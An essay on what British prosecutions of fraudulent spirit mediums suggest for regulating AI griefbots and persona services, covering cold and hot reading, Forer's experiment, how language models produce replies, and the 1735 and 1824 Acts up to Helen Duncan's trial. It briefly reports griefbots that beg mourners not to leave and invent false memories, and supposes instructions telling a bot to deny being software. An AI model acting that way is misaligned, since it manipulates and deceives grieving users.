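# What prosecutions of fraudulent spirit mediums teach about regulating AI impersonation services

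## Spirit mediums as a trade, and the AI services compared with them

Spiritualism is a movement that began in 1848. Its followers believe that the living can communicate with the spirits of the dead. A medium is a person who claims to pass on messages from those spirits or make them appear, and a sitting held for this purpose is called a séance. Many mediums charged money. British law at first punished the claim itself, under Acts of 1735 and 1824. From 1951 it punished only mediums who meant to deceive, and since 2008 it has treated them mainly as traders, under consumer law.

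An AI persona service is a paid or advertising-funded product in which software converses as a particular character or person, who may be living, dead or invented. Governments are still working out how to regulate these services. Mediumship is one of the few older trades with a long legal record on a similar problem, in which somebody pays to hear an absent person speak.

### How the trade began and what it charged

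In 1848 two sisters in upstate New York, Kate and Maggie Fox, aged 11 and 14, reported rapping noises in their family's house and attributed them to a murdered man buried under the basement floor. Millions of Americans came to believe they too could talk to the dead. Decades later, the rapping turned out to have been a prank. The historian Stephen Mihm, in *AI 'deathbots' are technology's latest spiritual craze* (2026), links the timing to the telegraph, which its inventors had shown to the public in 1844. Spiritualists also made this connection. Raps stood for letters, much as Morse's dots and dashes did, and the movement's first newspaper was called *The Spiritual Telegraph*.

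The practice reached Britain in 1852, when the American medium Maria Hayden came to London. According to The Victorian Web, a reference site on nineteenth-century Britain, she charged a guinea (one pound and one shilling) a head, or five guineas for a party of ten. Visitors sat at a table and put questions to the spirits. A rap meant yes and silence meant no. For longer answers, the visitor pointed to the letters of the alphabet in turn, and raps marked the letters that spelled the answer.

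Local mediums soon offered the same thing, and within twenty years they had societies and newspapers to advertise in. In December 1872 an association in Dalston, in east London, sold places at a séance for five shillings, or half that for members, and admitted at most twenty-five people. One London medium of the time received callers from noon until six every day but Sunday. Some mediums sold messages, delivered through raps, automatic writing or speech in a trance. Others sold spectacle, such as tables that tilted, mediums who rose into the air, and spirits who walked about the room. Florence Cook, one of the most famous Victorian mediums, appeared before her sitters as "Katie King", the daughter of a seventeenth-century buccaneer.

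The best figures for a later medium's earnings concern Helen Duncan, a Scotswoman who claimed to produce the bodies of the dead and whom a London court sent to prison in 1944. Her sitters at Portsmouth that January paid a little over 12 shillings each, which Vice converts to about £17 in modern money. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Medium Sent to Gaol* (1944) reported that she received £112 for six days' work there and estimated her income at £3,000 a year. The annual figure is a newspaper's guess about a woman who had just gone to prison, but it isn't absurd, because she could have earned that much in about twenty-seven weeks at the Portsmouth rate.

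### Bereavement and the size of the movement

In September 1915 a German shell killed Raymond Lodge, a young officer, near Ypres. Within about two weeks his father, the physicist Oliver Lodge, was receiving messages from him through mediums. The historian Michael Ledger-Lomas retells the story in UnHerd's *Can Silicon Valley raise the dead?* (2024). Lodge's book about the messages, *Raymond*, went through twelve editions in three years, and a great many other families were also consulting mediums.

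The number of societies connected to the Spiritualists' national union rose from 109 in 1914 to 305 in 1919, according to figures that *Spiritalismus vincit Mundum* (Kloosterman, 2014) takes from earlier studies. *No religion could be more spiritual than ours* (Glauber-Zimra and Huss, 2022) reports that the movement reached its greatest size in England between the wars, with an estimated 2,000 societies or more by 1934, and attributes the growth partly to mass bereavement. Bereavement seems to be only part of the explanation. Kloosterman points out that Spiritualism also gained ground in the Netherlands during the war, and the Dutch had no comparable losses.

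The York Spiritualist Society had 357 members between 1899 and 1909 and 137 between 1914 and 1918, according to Everyday Lives in War's *Supernatural Beliefs*, a web history of the home front. That is about 32 per year in the first period and 27 per year in the second, so the war brought York no rush of converts. But more people who would not normally have consulted a medium did so. They were customers more than believers, which matters for regulation because a newly bereaved customer with no experience of mediums is about the easiest to cheat.

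*Séance Sitters, Ghost Hunters, Spiritualists, and Theosophists* (Gildart, 2018) describes how the Second World War raised demand for mediums again. The war also strengthened the Spiritualists' position in Parliament. They objected that the old Acts caught honest mediums along with impostors. On 1 December 1950 the Labour MP Walter Monslow, a Methodist, moved the Bill that became the Fraudulent Mediums Act 1951. The debate in Hansard (1950), the official record of Parliament, contains the usual figures for the movement's size at the time: 1,000 churches, grouped in two main organisations, and 50,000 active members. Monslow added that thousands more attended services without joining.

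As the Bill's sponsor, he had good reason to present a large and respectable body of worshippers. Even so, the membership figure probably understates the market for mediums. Another MP cited a January 1947 survey by the research organisation Mass Observation, which found that 35 people in every 100 believed in Spiritualism. The same survey found that 86 in 100 believed in telepathy, so it was measuring a general willingness to believe, but mediums needed that willingness in their customers.

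Two supporters of the Bill explained why war created customers for mediums. Arthur Colegate said that mediums were tempted to offer distressed parents contact with a dead son or daughter, and that the parents were tempted to accept. Gordon Lang, who had met such families as a minister of religion, thought the cause was the lack of a body. In wartime, families at home often had no funeral and no grave to visit, so they found it hard to believe the death had happened and looked for somebody who could tell them for certain. Lang did not mind if people found comfort that way, but he wanted the law to stop anyone from making "a commercial thing" out of their grief.

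### What the AI services sell

The AI products most like a séance are griefbots, which are personas built to converse like a particular dead person, usually from that person's messages or recordings. Early griefbots could only repeat the dead person's words. In 2018 the futurist Ray Kurzweil made a text-message replica of his father that answered questions with quotations from his father's papers. Newer griefbots generate new sentences in something like the dead person's style. Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025) is a journalist's account of building one on Project December, a service that the video game designer Jason Rohrer started in 2020.

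Other firms sign people up before they die. HereAfter AI interviews its customers about their lives so that relatives can later question a chatbot. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) notes that Re;memory, from the South Korean company DeepBrain AI, requires a seven-hour session of filming and interviews.

*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) reports that a text service may charge a few US dollars a session and a custom video avatar thousands, while some Chinese start-ups will turn a photograph into a moving, speaking likeness for 20 yuan, or about three dollars. The cheapest services cost well under the price of a seat at Duncan's séance, by Vice's conversion. The larger difference is in capacity, since the Dalston association had twenty-five chairs and its medium could sit for only so many hours, while software can hold many sittings at once, at any time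 of night.

Griefbots are still a small trade. One Chinese engineer said he had helped more than 600 families have a "reunion" with their dead, and Morris and Brubaker put the customers of China's "digital immortality" companies in the thousands. The mass market is in companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which are AI personas designed for a continuing personal relationship with the user. Replika's users have treated it as a friend, a partner or a mentor. Scientific American puts the number of people who talk to fictional AI companions in the hundreds of millions, without naming a survey. The two kinds overlap, since some mourners have made their griefbots on Replika or Character.AI, and others have simply told ChatGPT or Gemini whom to imitate.

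Celebrity personas imitate famous people. Character.AI has offered a William Shakespeare, and the Musée d'Orsay in Paris commissioned a Vincent van Gogh from a start-up, which built it from the painter's writings. "Expert" personas present themselves as therapists, lawyers or financial advisers, and need not be modelled on anyone. Of all these products, expert personas make the claim most like a medium's, because the customer relies on an ability that the speaker may not have.

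Voice and video cloning produces a digital replica, a computer-generated likeness of a real person's voice or appearance. In 2025 the family of Chris Pelkey, who had been shot dead in Arizona, played a video at his killer's sentencing in which a replica of Pelkey forgave the killer, using words written by Pelkey's sister. A replica that reads a script is not a persona service in the sense used here, because it does not converse, but the same tools can give a chatbot a face and a voice.

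### Who is deceived

These products raise different legal problems depending on who, if anyone, ends up with a false belief, so it helps to separate three situations.

In open imitation, the customer knows that software is imitating someone. The Scientific American journalist, for example, never thought he was talking to the dead when he used Project December. He gave it a dozen or so of his late father's emails and letters and a description of about 100 words, then asked the resulting chatbot why it had always been so selfish. Some of its answers sounded like his father and others like a newspaper.

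Concealed imitation leads the customer to believe that the persona is a real person, or that it has powers or qualifications it lacks. The same article mentions a 76-year-old man with dementia whom a chatbot misled into believing he was texting a real woman. Another user might have seen through the same messages at once. Whether an imitation is open or concealed therefore depends on the customer as well as the product, which makes it hard to write a rule that sorts products in advance.

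In imitation of others, the customer knows the imitation is fake and uses it to deceive somebody else. Spitale and Germani note that fraudsters have cloned voices to trick relatives out of money. Morris and Brubaker imagine a milder case, in which a busy professional's AI clone answers her less important emails so well that her correspondents think she wrote the replies.

If anyone was deceived at a séance, it was the medium's own customer. A medium who sincerely believed in the messages could be wrong every time without lying. Thomas Brooks, the Labour MP who seconded the 1950 Bill and had sat with mediums for over forty years, told the House that they were honest, decent folk. A dishonest medium belongs under concealed imitation, whereas a griefbot usually belongs under open imitation, with the case of the journalist and his father. This difference is the main difficulty in comparing the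 two trades.

### The comparison with séances, and the objection to it

Many people, including some sellers, compare AI services that imitate the dead with spirit mediums. A start-up called Seance AI has advertised its product with the line "AI meets the afterlife, and love endures beyond the veil", though Spitale and Germani think the company is joking. Morris and Brubaker mention in passing that mediums tried to reach the dead with telegraphs and wireless sets. Mihm goes furthest, calling the new bots direct descendants of Spiritualism because the telegraph, photography and the telephone each prompted new attempts to contact the dead. That pattern explains why such products appear when they do, but it is little help in judging whether anyone is being cheated.

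Ledger-Lomas makes the most careful comparison. He argues in UnHerd that both trades assume people live on in their words. In *Raymond*, Oliver Lodge presented his son's letters from the front before introducing his son's spirit, so that readers could hear the same voice in both. An engineer building a griefbot collects the same sort of material for a similar purpose. Lodge also used the technology of his day to explain the afterlife, comparing communication between spirits and mediums to a telephone exchange.

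But Ledger-Lomas also sees that griefbot users simulate immortality, whereas the Lodges hoped it was real. In the Lodges' account, Raymond attended lectures in the next world and was expected to go on learning, while a griefbot can only carry on a past that has ended. Ledger-Lomas does not treat the Lodges as dupes. They withheld their names from mediums when they could, and Raymond's mother wrote a note asking for assurance that it was really him and "no sham".

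The cartoonist Amy Kurzweil, Ray Kurzweil's daughter, and the philosopher Daniel Story consider that difference decisive. In work that Scientific American describes, they argue that a griefbot is a kind of fiction. People cry over a character in a novel without believing the character exists, and someone can talk to a bot of their father in the same way. On this view, a griefbot makes no supernatural claim, so a law against false mediums would not cover it.

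The limited direct evidence favours the AI services. In a 2023 study, Anna Xygkou of the University of Kent and her colleagues interviewed ten grieving people who had used such bots. None was confused about what the bot was, and they rated the bots as more helpful in grief than even close friends, partly because a bot never grew impatient with them. But interviews with ten willing users cannot show how often confusion happens, and are unlikely to include the people most at risk. Mary-Frances O'Connor, a psychologist at the University of Arizona who studies grief, worries most about people in the first shock of a loss. In one study, about a third of them felt that the dead person had already been in contact. Spitale and Germani fear that a user who knows the bot is software may gradually begin to make decisions because "my AI mom said so".

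The objection still defeats the simplest version of the comparison, because a fraudulent medium lied about where the words came from, whereas an honest griefbot company tells its customers the source. The comparison holds better for concealed imitation, where the seller misrepresents who is speaking. The customers of the two trades are also comparable, since Lang's bereaved families would have been vulnerable even to a seller who told them no lies. O'Connor gives the present-day example of a griefbot that asks the mourner not to end the conversation. That request makes no claim about an afterlife, but it could keep a grieving person paying for months.

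## How a medium and a language model each imitate a person

A fraudulent medium has to find words that a stranger will accept as coming from a particular dead person. The builder of a griefbot has the same task but much better material. In either case, the customer may hear something that seems too personal for an outsider to know, and what the law can do about it depends largely on where that detail came from.

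### A cold reading from start to finish

Cold reading means seeming to know a stranger by making general guesses and building on the stranger's reactions. Ray Hyman, who wrote *Cold Reading* (1977), was a psychologist at the University of Oregon and had read palms for money in his teens.

Before anybody speaks, the reader looks at the customer's age, clothes, jewellery and hands, and guesses what sort of problem has brought her. Hyman retells a case from the 1930s in which a young woman came in wearing expensive jewellery, a wedding ring, a cheap black dress and shoes of a kind then sold for people with bad feet. The reader took her for a recent widow who had lost her income and now worked standing up. Most of his female customers came about love or money, so he guessed that a man had proposed and that she felt guilty about accepting so soon. He was right, and he told her to accept.

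Next the reader tells the customer that he may not express everything exactly, and that she must fit his words to her own life. Hyman considers this the most important of his thirteen rules. It makes every failure the customer's fault and prompts her to search her memory for anything that matches.

The medium then makes a broad opening guess. SMU's *Cold Reading, Talking to the Dead*, a teaching page from an American university, gives the example of a medium who claims to sense somebody important whose name begins with J or G, both very common initials. A medium with a full theatre can guess even more freely. Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, an article by Chris Roe in an online reference work on psychical research, mentions a stage show in which the American medium Rebecca Rosen offered 72 different first names.

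The reader adjusts what he says to the customer's reactions. He goes further if she nods or leans forward, and tries another general topic if she frowns. He also "fishes" by phrasing a question as a statement and waiting for her to answer it and add something. He remembers what she adds, changes the subject, and later presents it as his own discovery. Roe calls this part "warm reading" because the customer supplies the facts in words. She may not realize she has done so. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reader whose client talked for three-quarters of the session and afterwards insisted that she had not uttered a word.

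The weakest part of the usual account is its claim that customers remember a reading's hits better than its misses. Roe found little evidence for this. There is better evidence that people remember statements as more accurate than they were, though much of it is anecdotal. The magician James Randi watched a psychic tell a Canadian television host that January had some strong connection with a person. The host, though sceptical of the reading as a whole, later recalled that the psychic had worked out the month of his birthday.

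### Forer's identical sketches

Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes the classic experiment on why general statements seem personal. Forer gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later he handed each of them a personality sketch with the student's name on it. All the sketches contained the same thirteen statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

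He asked the students to rate the sketch from zero to five for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it five, eighteen gave it four, four gave it three and one gave it two, an average of 4.26. On average they accepted 10.2 of the thirteen statements as true. Only two students accepted all thirteen, so at least fourteen of the sixteen who gave the sketch a five had rejected or doubted at least one statement.

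The questionnaire had played no part in producing the sketch, but students rated it slightly higher, with only one rating below four out of five. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a two, yet rated the questionnaire at four. Forer concluded that a few apparent hits can create trust in a method even when the customer can see that some of the results are wrong.

It was a classroom demonstration with no comparison group, but later experiments included comparisons. In 1955 the psychologist Norman Sundberg gave 44 students two sketches each, one written by experienced psychologists from the student's own test results and one fake. Hyman reports that 26 of the 44 chose the fake as the better description. C. R. Snyder's group at the University of Kansas presented a stock sketch as astrology. People who were told only that it fitted everyone rated it about 3.2 out of 5.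 Those who had first given the year and month of their birth rated it 3.76, and those who had also given the day rated it higher still. The same words seem more personal to customers who have handed over more information, and a griefbot service usually begins by asking for a dead relative's messages.

People who give readings can fool themselves in the same way. Hyman's satisfied clients made him a firm believer in palmistry, until a professional mentalist suggested he tell people the opposite of what their palms indicated. The reversed readings were just as successful. A customer's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a reading was accurate and no evidence that the reader was lying.

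### Hot reading and William Roy's microphones

In hot reading, a medium secretly gathers facts about a sitter beforehand and presents them as messages from a spirit. William Roy, a British medium whose real name was William Plowright, did this on a large scale until he was exposed in 1955. When people wrote to ask for a sitting, he looked up their relatives in the registry of births, deaths and marriages. When they arrived, he had them leave their coats and bags outside the séance room, where an accomplice searched them for letters, tickets and bills. A hidden microphone picked up what the sitters said to one another while they waited. Roy recorded what he learned in a card index and worked it into the messages.

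Roy also faked spirit voices with the help of an accomplice in the next room, who spoke into a microphone or played tape recordings. Wires ran through the wall and under the carpet to a hearing aid on Roy's wrist, which he had converted into a tiny loudspeaker, so that a spirit seemed to speak out of the air. In 1958 he sold his confession to the *Sunday Pictorial*, which printed it in five instalments with photographs of the equipment. He admitted making more than £50,000 from his sitters. He then went back to work under the name "Bill Silver" until he died in 1977.

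Lamont (2001), in *Magic and Miracles in Victorian Britain*, separates "mental" phenomena, such as the answer to a question that a sitter has only thought, from "physical" ones, such as a table that floats. Roy combined the two. His card index supplied the content of a message, and his wrist speaker made a spirit seem present to deliver it. A company that combines a dead man's emails with a clone of his voice does much the same, although its customer usually knows about both.

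### How a griefbot produces a reply

The builder first collects material. Start-ups now work from emails, photographs and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. In one of the earliest well-known cases, the engineer Eugenia Kuyda, who also founded Replika, used text messages to make a bot of her friend Roman after he died in an accident. The bot was open to the public, and Morris and Brubaker note that his friends and family had mixed reactions.

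The builder then has to connect this material to a language model, software that has learned from a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next. Kuyda trained a neural network on Roman's messages. Training of this kind adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions resemble the person's writing. A cheaper method is to leave the model unchanged and give it hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that describe whom to imitate and how that person talked. The builder may also include sample messages in the prompt.

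When the user types something, the model receives a single text containing the instructions, any samples, and the conversation so far. It calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. The reply is a likely continuation of that text, and unless the builder adds a separate check, no step compares it with what happened in the dead person's life.

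Each new message from the user becomes part of the text the model uses to predict its next reply. If a daughter writes that her father was always angry with her, the reply becomes more likely to portray him as angry or apologetic. *Remember You* (2026), a study of how people use these bots to rebuild memories of the dead, notes that a bot's apparent personality may change as a user keeps talking to it.

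### Two invented exchanges

Imagine a medium sitting with a woman of about seventy who is wearing a man's watch. He says he has an older gentleman with him and feels something in the chest. She says that will be Ken, and that it was his heart. The medium asks whether Ken liked to be out of doors, and she laughs and says nobody could get him out of the greenhouse. They talk about her sister for a while. Then, as she puts on her coat, the medium adds that Ken doesn't want her to worry about the greenhouse. That evening she tells her daughter that the man knew about Ken's heart and even the greenhouse.

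Suppose Daniel has given a griefbot service 300 of his late mother's text messages and a note describing her as a nurse who fussed about the cold. He types that he got the job in Leeds and is dreading Monday. The bot replies, "Leeds is freezing. Take a proper coat, love." He says he has hardly spoken to anyone since the funeral. The bot replies, "You always did go quiet when you were sad. When the rabbit died, you sat under the stairs for a whole afternoon." Daniel did have a rabbit, but he doesn't remember sitting under the stairs.

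| Exchange | Convincing detail | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | An older man, something in the chest | A guess that fits many widows of seventy |
| Medium | Ken and his heart | The sitter |
| Medium | The greenhouse | The sitter, some minutes earlier |
| Griefbot | The job in Leeds | Daniel, in the same conversation |
| Griefbot | "A proper coat, love" | His mother's messages and his own note |
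| Griefbot | Going quiet when sad | A general statement, true of most people |
| Griefbot | The rabbit | One of the 300 messages |
| Griefbot | The afternoon under the stairs | The model made it up |

The medium relied on one good guess and patient listening. The griefbot also had real information, which Daniel had knowingly given it. Roy needed an accomplice and a card index to get that kind of information. But the bot invented the detail about the stairs. A medium who guessed at something so specific would nearly always be wrong, and the sitter would usually notice. The bot's invention was harder to notice because it came alongside a true detail, was phrased the way Daniel's mother spoke, and concerned a day he was too young to remember well.

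### Are chatbots cold readers?

In 1977 Hyman described "Doctor", a version of Joseph Weizenbaum's early conversation program, as a primitive cold reader, because it turned the user's statements into questions and fell back on stock phrases when it had no match for them. The best-known modern version of this comparison is *The LLMentalist Effect* (2023), an essay by the web developer Baldur Bjarnason that tries to explain why so many people find chatbots intelligent.

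Bjarnason matches a stage psychic's act to a chatbot conversation in six steps. Believers select themselves as the audience. Publicity sets the scene, and warnings about "hallucinations" excuse errors in advance, as a medium's talk of faint spirits does. The user then types a prompt and gets an answer that sounds specific but is statistically generic. Users who find it convincing keep asking, fit each answer to their own situation, and come away believing that something understood them. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their replies, and Bjarnason guesses that badly paid raters with no time to check facts will reward a confident, agreeable tone, so that the industry built a mechanical psychic by accident.

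The comparison between mediums and language models holds up well for the user's role. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of Chinese social media users who have chatbots tell their fortunes, attributes the apparent accuracy mainly to the Forer effect and confirmation bias, and also to users selectively posting the successes. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) tested reactions to fictitious predictions that people believed came from an AI, and found that favourable ones seemed more valid, personal and reliable. Both studies concern predictions that were not based on any information, which is where a comparison with fortune-telling ought to work.

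Bjarnason's argument fails where a model's output contains specific information. Freethought Blogs' *A psychic's con* (2025) complains that his opening statements close off enquiry. One of them, that a model's reasoning would be "completely unexplained" if it were real, does rule out real reasoning before he has tested for it. The argument is also out of date, since language models now produce long mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line, and vague phrases would not pass that check.

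Forer wrote that a description proves something only if it distinguishes one client from another. Ken's chest would fit thousands of widows, but the coat, the "love" and the rabbit together would fit very few mothers other than Daniel's. A griefbot built from many messages is therefore more like hot reading than cold reading, but without the secrecy. One built from only a short description is closer to warm reading, because most of what it gives back is what the user put in.

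A model can also invent details and state them in the same way as true ones. This isn't quite cold reading, in which a medium guesses and watches for a reaction, or hot reading, in which he repeats what he has found out. Telling the model to stay in character as somebody's mother probably makes the problem worse, because she would rarely have said "I don't know."

### What users notice

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 bereaved people, aged 22 to 50, chat with bots based on someone they had lost. Each participant first filled in a short survey about the relationship and the dead person's character and way of talking. A researcher entered these descriptions into GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, relayed messages between the participant and the model through Zoom's chat window, and lightly edited the replies. Each participant spent about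 twenty minutes with a bot that spoke as the dead person and another twenty with one that spoke about the dead person, in random order.

Most participants found the first-person version closer and more believable. One said that it gave her the closure she needed. Another thanked the imitation of her grandmother for keeping the grandmother's promise to visit after death. Manner mattered more than accuracy. One man lost all belief in the bot over a single greeting that his stepfather would never have used, even though it had got his stepfather's background right. A fourth participant was startled by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered how the bot had come up with it. Like the statements in Forer's sketch, the question would fit almost any grieving person.

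Several people also ignored the difference between the two versions. Even when the bot introduced itself as describing a grandparent, they immediately began writing to "grandma" or "grandpa". Nobody was deceived in the ordinary sense, because the researchers had explained that it was software and introduced the operator. But this suggests that the wording of an introduction has limited effect on how a mourner behaves a minute later, which matters for any law that relies on notices. Each person had only one session, so the study can't show what months of use would do. Several worried about dependence, more often for a relative than for themselves.

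Over longer use, a griefbot can leave a customer with a false belief about her own childhood, even if the company is entirely honest about selling software. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai interviewed 26 people who had talked to simulations of their dead for at least a month. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) retells the case of a woman who showed a photograph to a bot of her grandmother. The bot replied that it had been windy that day, and that she had refused her scarf as a girl and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck. The woman could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the bot had invented it, and her grandmother, the only person who could have told her, was dead. In November 2026 the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward published a paper that calls this harm "mnemonic distortion".

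Peter Tracey deliberately built the kind of cold reader that Bjarnason thought the industry had made by accident. His PhD thesis at the University of Salford, *Immediate and Accessible Grief Treatment via Cold Reading Chatbots*, describes a chatbot that plays a psychic medium for people with prolonged grief disorder, in which severe grief lasts beyond six or twelve months. He puts the disorder's rate at about one bereavement in ten and says that half of patients wait more than three months for treatment. Tracey chose cold reading because it requires no information about the dead, and many patients don't have the saved messages needed to make a griefbot.

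He tried three designs. The first followed a written script and could complete a simple reading but not depart from the script. The second looked up the closest line in a collection of dialogue, and it sounded like a medium but repeated itself. The third generated its own sentences and picked up some general conversation, but struggled to learn the technique from the data he had. Three experts in psychology assessed the idea. All of them supported using chatbots to treat prolonged grief. Two accepted the imitation medium, and the third suggested imitating a grief therapist instead. Their opinions don't establish whether it would help a patient. Legally, it is an odd hybrid, because the patient would know that the medium was software but might still take comfort from a claim to reach the dead that the software's maker knows to be false.

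### What a court would need

The best evidence against a physical medium was an object. The researcher Harry Price photographed Helen Duncan's séances, and according to the Psi Encyclopedia, the photographs showed that a spirit hand was a rubber glove, a spirit child's face came from a magazine cover, and safety pins held the cheesecloth in shape. A witness might be enough without a camera, since, as Donald West observed in *Séance-Room Phenomena*, it took only one over-bold visitor to switch on a light. Roy's card index would have been better evidence than either, because a note about a sitter's family written before the sitting proves that the medium knew the information did not come from a spirit.

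A cold reader leaves no props behind, so a case against him rests on people's memories of a conversation. The tea-leaf reader's client would have sworn in good faith to something false. Memories can also shift the other way once people learn they were fooled. Three weeks after his experiment, Forer asked 32 students to recall the marks they had given the sketch. Of the sixteen who had given it five, eight now remembered a lower mark, and nobody remembered a higher one. Some customers won't complain. After the British performer Ian Rowland gave a fake reading for American television, one participant learned the truth and replied, as Skeptic's *How to Convince People You Are Psychic* reports, "To me it doesn't matter".

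An AI persona service can keep the verbatim record that those cases lacked. A court would want the hidden instructions, the material that the customer or company supplied, the model version, any extra training it had, and the complete timestamped conversation. The instructions are the closest equivalent to Roy's card index. If they tell the model to deny being software, claim a therapist's licence or beg a mourner not to leave, they are written evidence of the company's purpose. If they contain nothing of the kind and the model begged anyway, a prosecutor has a harder case, because the behaviour may have come from training on users' approval without anyone having chosen it.

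The company usually holds these records and may delete them before anybody asks for them. Running the same prompt again proves little because the reply may differ by chance, so the saved conversation matters more than any later reconstruction. With it, a court could settle some questions that no witness could, such as whether anyone had ever told the bot about a scarf. Nobody can now find out whether it was windy on the day of the photograph.

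## Laws that ban the claim itself

It is hard to prove what a medium who uses cold reading believed, but easy to prove that he claimed to hear from the dead and took money for it. A law that bans the claim itself punishes people for professing a power or status, whether or not they are dishonest. Judges and ministers disagreed for decades about whether two British Acts worked this way.

### The Acts of 1735 and 1824

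Parliament made witchcraft a capital crime in 1542, repealed that Act five years later, and in 1563 passed a new one that reserved death for the more harmful cases. James I's Act of 1604 extended the death penalty to anyone who invoked an evil spirit, whether or not harm followed. Hickman recounts in *Smoke, spirits and statute* that by 1702 judges were starting to punish the accusers instead. The Witchcraft Act 1735 ended all prosecutions for witchcraft, sorcery, "inchantment" or conjuration.

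Section 4 of that Act created a new offence in their place. It applied to anyone who pretended to use such arts, undertook to tell fortunes, or pretended to find stolen goods by occult skill. The penalty was a year in prison and, originally, an appearance in the pillory every three months. In the same section, Parliament explained that "ignorant Persons are frequently deluded and defrauded" by people claiming these powers. Since the law no longer recognised the powers, a court did not need to decide whether the accused had them.

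Even under a law that banned the claim itself, a court might have had to ask whether the person was sincere, depending on what "pretend" meant. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1951), Lord Dowding, the wartime head of RAF Fighter Command and a Spiritualist, argued that "pretend" had originally meant "claim", as in Charles Edward Stuart's nickname, the Young Pretender. On that reading, a medium who admitted to being a medium had admitted the offence. If "pretend" meant "feign", the prosecutor had to show that the medium was faking.

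The Vagrancy Act 1824 had a similar ambiguity. Section 4 covered "every Person pretending or professing to tell Fortunes, or using any subtle Craft" to deceive and impose on the public, "by Palmistry or otherwise". It classed them as rogues and vagabonds, along with people who slept in barns, displayed their wounds to beg for money, or carried burglars' tools. A magistrate could sentence any of them to up to three months' hard labour in prison without a jury. Because the section mentions deception after "subtle Craft", a reader could take deception to be required for fortune-telling as well, or could conclude that telling fortunes was an offence by itself.

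### How séances came under the 1824 Act

Parliament did not have the new mediums in mind when it passed the Vagrancy Act in 1824. Police first used the Act against them in 1876, when a London magistrate convicted the American medium Henry Slade and magistrates in Huddersfield convicted Francis Ward Monck, a former minister from Bristol. The Spectator reported an allegation that false hands and musical boxes had been found among Monck's belongings. His counsel said he was a man of independent means who kept a carriage and a yacht. The Waikato Times reported a witness's evidence that Monck, when challenged, threatened to split the man's skull with a poker, then begged him not to tell anyone.

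Monck appealed on a point of law, and the Court of Exchequer decided *Monck v Hilton* in February 1877. According to The Spectator's account of the judgment, Baron Cleasby said the court had to decide only whether fraud at a séance was the kind of fraud that the Act covered. It would not reconsider whether Monck had cheated, because the magistrates had already found that he had, or decide whether any medium had real powers.

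The words "or otherwise" were the problem for Monck. Cleasby reasoned that Parliament must have meant them to cover something beyond palmistry and fortune-telling, and he could think of nothing closer to a palmist's deceit than trickery passed off as the work of spirits. Baron Pollock agreed, and the court upheld the conviction.

The decision was narrower than its later reputation suggests. The court extended the Act to mediums who, like Monck, used tricks, but did not decide how to treat mediums who used none.

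### Whether honest belief was a defence

In 1893 the Home Secretary, H. H. Asquith, told MPs that palmistry was not illegal as far as he knew, and that "the essence of the offence" was the intention to impose on people. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1911), a minister repeated this answer and said the police still followed it. The MP who had raised the subject was not satisfied, and quoted a London magistrate who had felt some pity for a fortune-teller because she was the only one caught while others with more fashionable customers advertised openly in the West End.

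The courts were less consistent. Lawyers generally read *Davis v Curry* (1918), a High Court decision, as requiring an intent to deceive and so giving sincere fortune-tellers a defence. The Daily Mirror's *Psychist's "Throne"* (1917) probably describes the same case, since the names and dates fit. Police raided Mrs Mary Davies's Regent Street premises and found her in masonic regalia on what Detective-Inspector Curry called a sort of throne, with ten people around her in masons' aprons. Sarah Gardner had paid her 10s. 6d. and asked about a soldier husband who had not written for three weeks. Davies said she could see him "rushing on, full of life". The paper calls Gardner "Miss", so the police may have invented the husband as a test.

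A magistrate, Mr Bankes, applied the more lenient view in 1919. The Taranaki Daily News (1919) reported that a woman charged four shillings, held a bracelet to her forehead and described future events that she said the spirits had predicted. The magistrate said he could not tell whether anyone could foretell the future, but he was convinced she believed she could. He therefore found no intention to deceive and dismissed the charge.

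Two years later, in *Stonehouse v Masson*, five High Court judges rejected that defence. They held that a court trying someone for professing to tell fortunes did not need to find out whether she believed in her power. The Lord Chief Justice called fortune-telling a public mischief that injured many credulous people. The Spectator (1921) welcomed the ruling because contradictory decisions had hampered the police. The judges had gone further than the Home Office, which still described the offence as deliberate imposition.

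From 1921, a fortune-teller was guilty even if she was sincere. The law was less clear for a sincere medium who passed on messages but made no predictions, because she came under the "subtle craft" words, which did mention deceiving. This distinction was hard to maintain in practice, since a customer who asked a spirit for news of a missing soldier usually wanted to know about his future as well.

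### The trial of Helen Duncan

The best-recorded prosecution under either Act is *R v Duncan* (1944). Bechhofer Roberts (1945) printed almost the whole trial in *The Trial of Mrs. Duncan*, with a foreword that leaves little doubt that he was sceptical. Helen Duncan had already been convicted once, in 1933, when an Edinburgh court fined her £10 after a sitter grabbed a supposed spirit child called Peggy and it turned out to be a piece of cloth.

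The Portsmouth séances took place above a druggist's shop, in a room registered as a church. The shopkeeper, Ernest Homer, ran the church with his partner, Elizabeth Jones, known as Mrs Homer. In January 1944 a naval lieutenant, Stanley Worth, bought seats for himself and a naval surgeon, whom he had described to Mrs Homer as a sceptic. On 14 January the two men found slips with the sitters' names on the chairs and accidentally sat in each other's places.

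Three women watched Duncan undress and put on black clothes that the sitters had inspected. She sat behind curtains and seemed to fall into a trance, with only a dim red lamp left on. A white figure appeared between the curtains, and the regular sitters greeted it as Albert, Duncan's spirit guide. Albert announced a woman who had died of trouble in the lower part of her body, and said she had come for the man sitting where the surgeon should have been. Worth asked the next white figure if it was his aunt, and it said yes. Albert then offered him a sister. Worth said his only sister was alive, and Albert explained that this one had been premature. When Worth asked his mother, she said she had never had a premature baby. Other people saw the spirits of a cat, a parrot, a rabbit and a policeman.

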